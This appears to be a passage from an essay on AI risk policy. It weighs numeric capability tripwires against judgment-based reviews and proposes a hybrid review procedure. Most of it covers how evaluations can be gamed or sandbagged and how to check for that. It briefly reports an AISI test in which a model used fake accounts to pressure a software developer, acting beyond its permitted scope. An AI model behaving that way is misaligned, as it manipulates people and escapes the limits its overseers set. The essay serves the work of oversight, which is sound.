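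The same case supplies the best argument against numeric tripwires. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to Brinsa, the confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A rule that took effect at exactly 2 would therefore be less precise than it looked, because whether it took effect would depend on which assumption the analyst preferred.

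One reply is to account for the uncertainty in the rule. Raman and colleagues describe two versions, one that compares the average estimate with the threshold and one that compares the upper end of the confidence interval. With a threshold of 2, an estimate of 1.9 with an interval reaching 2.8 would pass the first version but not the second. They recommend testing a larger sample when the interval overlaps the threshold. That works when the uncertainty comes from too few tests. But a larger sample of the same benchmarks would not have resolved the disagreement about task difficulty, so the policy should also specify the calculation method in advance.

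Critics of numeric triggers also worry that a company could game them by training its model on tasks like those in the test, or by putting less effort into finding prompts that bring out the model's full ability. But decisions based on judgment are open to the same pressure and leave fewer traces. An outside tester with secret tasks can make gaming harder. Publishing every detail would make a trigger easier to check, but it would also help people who want to stay below the limit. A developer could publish the rule and the required response, keep the test questions private, and give an auditor the full version. For a limit on usage flags, it could publish only a cryptographic fingerprint of the number, which would let the auditor prove later that nobody had changed it.

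The objection that numeric limits miss harms nobody modeled is more serious. Before the AISI test, few people would have set a limit on how often a model uses fake accounts to pressure a software developer. A broader metric, such as the number of actions outside the permitted scope, would have counted this behavior, but somebody still had to read the transcripts to judge how serious it was. No list of metrics will cover every danger, and a company that stays within all its numeric limits may become less willing to listen to an expert who is worried about something else.

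Judgments about these risks can also be poorly reasoned, however. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a February report in which Anthropic concluded that the risk from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since, and said the report did not adequately support it. The staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. The conclusion was probably right, but Anthropic could have reached it by the same process even if the model had been dangerous.

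These arguments favor a hybrid in which crossing a numeric threshold triggers a mandatory review, and people decide what the review means. The threshold can then be set cautiously, because a false alarm takes up some weeks of experts' time but doesn't cancel a model, and the earlier formula gives a low cutoff when false alarms do little harm.

For the hacking test, the hybrid could work like this:

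1. The review starts when the score reaches 47%, with the method of testing fixed in advance.
2. Until it ends, the developer does not give the model to more users or connect it to new tools.
3. Outside experts test the model with better prompts, new tasks and access to the relevant internal data.
4. They state what result would have changed their conclusion, and how likely their methods were to find a real danger.
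5. If they cannot rule out danger by a set date, the stronger safeguards apply.
6. If they can, they set the score at which the next review must begin.

The restriction in the second step gives the company a reason to finish the review, and the fifth step keeps it from benefiting from delay. The sixth step deals with the alarm that never clears, but reviewers could use it to keep raising the next limit. The policy therefore needs a final level, such as 70%, at which the safeguards apply whatever the reviewers conclude.

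Crossing a tripwire must start a review, but a score below the limit must not prevent one. Any tester, employee or outside expert with a specific concern should also be able to request a review, because some dangers will have no metric until after the first incident. If requests become frequent, the company can rank them by severity, but it should record its reasons for each refusal so that an auditor can compare them with what happened later.
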